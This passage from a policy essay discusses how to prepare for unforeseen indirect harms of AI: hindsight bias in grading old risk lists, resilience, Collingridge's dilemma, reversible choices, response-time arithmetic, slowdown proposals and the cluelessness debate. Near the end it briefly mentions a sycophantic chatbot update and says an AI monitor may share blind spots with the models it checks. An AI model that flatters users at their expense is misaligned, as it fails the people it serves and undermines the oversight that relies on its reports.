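Other old lists would have filled some of the gaps. Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 taxonomy, the starting point for the MIT repository, includes people relying too much on systems that seem human, which fits the first harm and perhaps the third. It has no entry for swamped institutions or lost skills. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* describes a 2019 survey in which researchers divided probability among several kinds of AI catastrophe. The median probability for "Other" was 20%, and the respondents' descriptions of it included a gradual erosion of human capabilities. That could cover the colonoscopy case, although the respondents had something much larger in mind.

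Østergaard, a psychiatrist, warned of delusions about two weeks before the AI researcher published the 2023 list, which did not include them. A team that had asked a few psychiatrists what worried them might have added delusions to its list two years before most of the reported cases.

### Hindsight in the matching

A more generous reader would count more matches in the same table. The 2023 list also calls for tools to detect anything that has "anomalous effects on human behavior", which would include delusions. Doctors' lost skills could fall under the entry on handing over important tasks. That makes five matches out of six. The list also has an entry for unexpected harms, which covers the memory chips and everything else. A strict reader who insisted on chatbots in the first row would find no matches.

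People who already know what happened tend to judge their own forecasts generously. In *Expert Political judgment*, his notes on Tetlock's book, Collins says that many experts claimed to have given what happened a higher probability than they really had. According to LeCompte, they also remembered other people's forecasts as less accurate than those forecasts were. An old list's author and a rival would therefore probably grade the list differently, even if both were trying to be fair.

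*AI 2027* says that its fictional company updates its models "frequently". The scenario's graders counted this as correct because companies now release new versions more often. A reader who commented on the grading had taken "frequently" to mean that the company would retrain its models every day or week, and would have given the prediction a B or B minus.

The column of earlier signs has the same problem. It lists a sign for every harm, which makes all six look foreseeable, but signs are easy to find once people know which harm occurred. In 2023 there were also signs of many harms that never developed, and nobody collects those.

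A fair comparison would need several precautions:

1. One group collects recorded harms without having seen the old lists, and describes each in a sentence that says who suffered and how.
2. The same group invents an equal number of plausible harms that did not happen.
3. Judges who can't tell which harms are real decide whether each is on a list. To count as named, an entry must describe the same mechanism and the same kind of victim.
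4. The researchers set aside any harm that people had already reported when the list came out.

The invented harms serve as a control, like a placebo in a drug trial. If judges find 60% of the real harms on a list and 50% of the invented ones, most of the matches come from vague wording, and the list's advantage is only ten percentage points. The judges would have to be people who don't follow AI news, because others would recognise many of the real harms.

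Tetlock's research suggests that graders could also guard against faulty memory by imagining how past events might have turned out differently. According to LeCompte, experts who did this remembered their old forecasts more accurately, though still imperfectly. But they gave the alternative histories probabilities that added up to well over 100%, so graders shouldn't use the exercise to estimate probabilities.

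Even a careful comparison would probably make the lists look more complete than they were, because researchers and journalists are more likely to record a harm if somebody has already warned them about it. Morrin and colleagues could study chatbot delusions because a support group had started collecting reports, but people may be suffering other harms that nobody has recorded.

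## Preparing for harms that cannot be named

A hospital with spare beds can use them for a disease that nobody predicted. Preparations like this don't depend on guessing the harm, so they offer some protection against what lists, scenarios and monitoring all miss.

### Anticipation and resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky distinguished two ways of dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting a harm and preventing it. Resilience means accepting that some harms will be surprises and building the means to recover and learn from them. Banning a dangerous drug is anticipation, while a drug industry that can develop treatments for new diseases is a form of resilience.

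Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain in *Risk and Safety* that anticipating a harm requires knowing what it will be, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. Nobody knows any of this about an unknown unknown. Resilience, they say, requires resources with many uses, such as knowledge, wealth, energy, communications and capable organisations.

Wildavsky and Wildavsky believe that free markets accumulate these resources best, and point out that people in rich countries live longer. This is weaker evidence for resilience than it seems, because rich countries also spend more on prevention. Typhoid killed about 270 in every million Americans a year in the early 1900s and fewer than one in a million by 1980. Much of that decline came from filtering and chlorinating water, which is a form of anticipation, although cities had learned to do it from earlier outbreaks.

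An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University treats AI as a "normal technology" like electricity and recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic AI risks. It lists "no regret" policies that should help however AI develops, including early warning systems, compulsory reporting of harm, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government.

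Some measures that sound general are less safe. The essay puts open release of AI models in a separate group, because it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI and Harvard, describes the opposite problem in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). Restricting access to powerful models may stop terrorists from using them, but it also concentrates power among the people who keep access. A planner can look for such problems by checking whether a measure would make any of the illustrative scenarios worse.

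### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting to fix harms until they appear is not a reliable plan, because by then they are often hard to fix. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, explained why in 1980. Early in a technology's development, people can change it but don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. However, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that the effects become clear only once people use the technology widely and build it into social and economic life.

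Suppose a city tries AI tutors with 200 pupils. It could end the trial in a week, but nobody can yet tell whether children who learn this way for ten years will find it harder to work with other people. Ten years later researchers can tell, but by then the city has laid off its human tutors and rewritten its exams around the software.

In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), Genus and Stirling complain that people who cite the dilemma rarely engage with Collingridge's remedies. He recommended keeping several options open and choosing technologies whose mistakes are quick and cheap to correct. He was wary of long lead times, large units, heavy investment and specialised infrastructure, which he studied in nuclear power stations, tower blocks and the space shuttle.

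Collingridge also described a "hedging circle", in which a forecast helps to make itself true. Energy planners expect demand to grow and build more power stations, consumers use the extra power, and the forecast looks correct. A city that stops hiring human tutors because it expects pupils to depend on AI ones could likewise help create the dependence it predicted.

### Keeping choices reversible

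Collingridge's name for the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision was "control cost". A planner can compare control costs without knowing what the mistake will be. With invented figures, the city might choose between two plans for the next five years:

| Plan | Running cost over five years | Cost of reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| Replace all human tutors with AI | $50 million | $60 million |
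| Use AI but keep a core of human tutors | $60 million | $10 million |

If p is the chance that the city will have to reverse its decision, the plans cost the same on average when

50 + 60p = 60 + 10p, so p = 20%

If the probability p of going back is above 20%, the plan that costs more at first is cheaper on average. The city still needs to estimate p, but the estimate can cover every reason for going back, even those nobody has thought of. It helps to reserve some probability for "something else".

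The calculation leaves out harm that occurs before anyone notices the mistake. It also assumes that people will reverse a decision when they should. Collingridge warned that experts and companies with a stake in a technology tend to resist criticism of it. Genus and Stirling give the example of a single scientific authority on lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. They add that Collingridge never explained how people affected by a technology would gain a real say over it.

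### Spare capacity and lost functions

A country needs less spare capacity when several possible harms can share it. Suppose a country faces ten possible harms, each with a 5% chance of occurring in a given year, and each would need 100 investigators. Separate teams would require 1,000 people. If the harms are independent, there is about a 99% chance that no more than two will occur in the same year, so 200 investigators who could work on any of them would nearly always be enough.

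The weak point is the assumption that the harms occur independently. If rapid progress in AI caused five of them at once, the shared team would be 300 people short. A country could prepare for this by training people who have other jobs, such as university scientists, and calling on them in an emergency.

Capacity is easier to share if planners organise it around what people would lose. Emergency planners call this the all-hazards approach. A hospital needs electricity whether a storm, a cyberattack or a strike has cut it off, so the same generator covers all three causes and others that nobody has listed. Britain's influenza masks were useful against Covid-19 for the same reason. For indirect AI risks, such a plan might include the following:

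| Function | One way to lose it | Preparation that doesn't depend on the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors can diagnose patients without AI | Their skills fade | Regular sessions in which doctors work unaided |
| Households have an income | AI replaces an occupation | Benefits that start within two weeks of any job loss |
| Regulators can check that products are safe | Applications outgrow the staff | A reserve laboratory, and legal power to suspend approvals |
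| Courts can settle disputes | AI-written lawsuits flood in | Retired judges who have agreed to return |

A short list of functions can cover many causes, but it can also have gaps. Few emergency plans would include people's sense of purpose, for example. Some harms also leave every listed function intact. The person in Amodei's example who lets an AI direct his whole life could still be healthy, well paid and never alone.

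### Harms that people cannot undo

Money spent on general capacity usually gives less protection against any one known threat than the same money spent on that threat. If 60 water pollution specialists can do the work of 100 general investigators, a country that is sure its problem will be polluted water should hire the specialists.

Resilience is also a poor defence against permanent harm, because people can't learn from a catastrophe that nobody survives. In milder cases they may learn too late. If doctors edit embryos in a way that damages people's temperament, better treatment for the first generation won't stop them from passing the edit on. Wildavsky thought resilience was usually better than prevention, but he accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

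The two approaches can be combined, since a country doesn't have to spend its whole safety budget on one of them:

| | People can name the harm | People can't name the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **They could undo it** | Watch for it and correct it | Build spare capacity |
| **They couldn't undo it** | Prevent it | Limit permanent steps and take them slowly |

The last cell is the hardest to prepare for, but people can often see that a step is permanent without knowing what might go wrong. Doctors know that an inherited genetic edit will last for generations, so they could require longer trials for it than for a drug that patients can stop taking.

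Delay can also cause harm. Wildavsky and Wildavsky criticise the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious or irreversible harm. They argue that its supporters overlook the harm that regulation can do to health. If regulators hold back a drug that would have saved 1,000 people, those deaths are irreversible too. So when a harm might be permanent, regulators have good reason to ask for more evidence, but not to impose an automatic ban.

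### When change outruns the response

Monitoring gives people time to respond only if they can observe, decide and act before a problem becomes too large. If a problem doubles every D months and the response takes R months, it grows in the meantime by a factor of

2^(R/D)

With a doubling time of six months and a response time of eighteen, the factor is 2³, or 8.

Suppose a government wants no more than 80,000 people to become seriously dependent on a new AI product, and its survey can detect the problem once there are 20,000. The results take six months, ministers take another six to agree on a rule, and companies take six more to comply. By then 160,000 people are dependent, twice the limit, even though the survey detected the problem at a quarter of the limit.

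The government could try to detect the problem at 10,000 people, but smaller numbers are harder to distinguish from chance. It could also respond faster, or the growth could slow down. This table gives the number of people affected when the response takes effect, starting from 20,000:

| Doubling time | 18-month response | 12-month response | 6-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 160,000 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
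| 12 months | 57,000 | 40,000 | 28,000 |
| 24 months | 34,000 | 28,000 | 24,000 |

Agreeing on the rule in advance would save the six months that ministers spend deciding, which would be just enough to keep the number within the limit. Stock exchanges use an extreme version of such a rule, automatic "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices move too sharply. Regulators introduced new ones after the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. A false alarm does limited damage because trading can soon restart.

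Few things keep doubling for long, so the formula works best for the early spread of a problem. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay argues that AI's effects on society will take decades. Electricity took nearly 40 years to raise productivity noticeably, because factories had to be redesigned around it. Although 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

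Those figures are two years old and describe changes that require organisations to reorganise, but a chatbot update like OpenAI's sycophantic one can reach users within days. Planners should therefore estimate a separate doubling time for each harm instead of using one for AI as a whole.

### Proposals to slow AI down

Slower development could give people more time to prepare. In January 2026 Amodei called substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", arguing that other companies would carry on, and so would authoritarian countries if democracies stopped. But he supported denying those countries advanced chips so that democracies could be a little more careful.

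By September he was arguing for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. The Associated Press reported that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

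Evaluators inside companies could shorten the time it takes to notice an unforeseen harm. Coordination could lengthen the harm's doubling time, but only if it slowed the activity that causes the harm. Many indirect harms come from the use of AI, and companies could still spread their existing models during a pause in training new ones. Barak warns that such a pause could even intensify the competition for customers.

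He also doubts that a pause would automatically help society to adapt. Governments reacted quickly to Covid-19 but have been slow to act on climate change, and he thinks AI may be more like climate change. In the example above, lengthening the doubling time from six months to twelve would cut the final number from 160,000 to 57,000. But if ministers felt less urgency and the response took three years, the number would be 160,000 again. Extra time is therefore most valuable when people have already decided how to use it, for example by training reviewers or recording baselines.

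### Using AI to anticipate harms

Amodei hopes that people can use AI itself "to anticipate and prevent these problems", though he says this is not guaranteed. Besides writing scenarios, AI could do work that takes people too long, such as examining every combination of twenty developments. A thousand copies of a model, each spending a minute on a combination, would finish in under 18 hours, while a human team would need more than eighty years. Barak adds that an AI monitor could read confidential records and then have its memory erased, and that nobody could hide wrongdoing from it by producing too many documents to read.

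AI would mainly speed up observation, because ministers would still have to agree and companies to comply. If it replaced the government's slow survey with immediate results, the response would take twelve months instead of eighteen, and the number of dependent people would reach 80,000 instead of 160,000.

The hope is also partly circular. Amodei's condition is that the AI is trustworthy, isn't the tool of an oppressive government and is "genuinely working on our behalf". People would have to establish all this before relying on its warnings, yet some of the harms they want warnings about are subtle failures to serve people's interests. A model that has learned to please its users may be a poor judge of whether pleasing them does harm. An AI monitor may also have the same blind spots as the models it checks, especially if the same company trained them all on similar data. Progress that helps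 AI find problems may also increase its ability to cause them.

AI can still help watch for harms despite the circularity, because people can check many of its warnings. If a model flags an apparent rise in kidney disease in towns that use a certain kind of packaging, doctors can examine the patients and chemists can test the packaging without having to trust the model. But if the model finds no problems, there may be nothing specific to check. Using AI as an extra source of warnings is therefore much safer than closing a disease registry or dismissing auditors because the AI has found nothing wrong.

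### Whether anyone can judge the overall effect

Some philosophers think that unawareness creates a deeper problem, because even a sensible precaution has consequences that nobody has conceived of. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, addresses people who want to do the most good overall, giving equal weight to everyone their actions affect, however distant in space or time. His argument goes like this:

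1. To prefer one action to another on these grounds, a person needs reason to expect that she would judge it better if she could add up all the consequences of both.
2. If her understanding of the consequences is too coarse, she has no reason to expect either action to come out better, or to expect them to come out equal.
3. Because of unawareness, her understanding of any two actions is that coarse.
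4. So she is never justified in preferring one action to another on these grounds.

For example, suppose planners expect a reserve laboratory to save 100 lives, but its unforeseen consequences could range from 1,000 lives lost to 1,000 saved. The total could be anywhere from 900 lost to 1,100 saved. If they improve the laboratory so that it saves 150, the range becomes 850 lost to 1,150 saved, and they still can't tell whether it does good overall.

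DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that nothing matters. People can still have other reasons to act, such as honesty or compassion.

DiGiovanni argues against assuming that the unknown consequences are as likely to be good as bad, and so cancel out and leave only the 100 lives to consider. Not knowing which way they point is no reason to think they balance exactly. Discovering a new consequence should also change what people expect from the ones they haven't found, which would upset any balance.

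West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, treats unawareness as a shortage of thinking time: a person may know all the relevant facts without having worked out what they imply. West argues that people can then estimate and set bounds on how much they are unaware of. The model seems to fit unexamined combinations of known facts well, but it is less convincing for harms that depend on concepts nobody has yet.

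West wrote his essay for a competition that an online forum held in August 2026 for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. According to Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, it attracted 76 essays. First prize went to the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who argued that people can rule out some actions even if they can't rank the rest. Suppose there are two plausible ways to value the unknown consequences:

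| Action | Value under the first | Value under the second |
|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | −10 |
| B | −10 | +10 |
| C | −2 | −2 |
| Toss a coin between A and B | 0 on average | 0 on average |

Nobody can rank C against A or B, because each comparison depends on which valuation is right. But the coin toss beats C under both valuations, which is a reason to reject C. One judge doubted that people could identify such actions in practice, and thought that being best under a single valuation was weak support for an action. The three judges, who included DiGiovanni, withheld a further prize of up to $50,000 because the essays hadn't significantly changed their minds.

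Another reply, known as bracketing, is to decide based on the consequences people can assess and set the others aside. One of the essays that shared second place defends a version that starts from individuals. Under this version, if a measure would clearly help a particular patient and nobody can say whether it would help or hurt anyone else, the patient's interest decides. DiGiovanni thinks people who accept bracketing should arguably prioritize near-term problems.

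The argument also applies to the advice that people who are clueless today should save money, do research and keep their options open until they know more. That advice would support most of the measures described above, but money saved for later might have paid for something that could only work now, and nobody can add up all the distant consequences of saving it either.

The most important reply for practical planning is about scale. DiGiovanni allows that people can trust their judgement about a limited goal if they understand how their actions bring it about and have succeeded consistently in similar cases. A health ministry that wants to reduce kidney disease among its citizens has good reason to think that testing drinking water helps, whatever the effects on distant galaxies. It has much less reason to be confident about how its measures would work in a society that goes through a century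 of change in a decade, because no ministry has experience of that.
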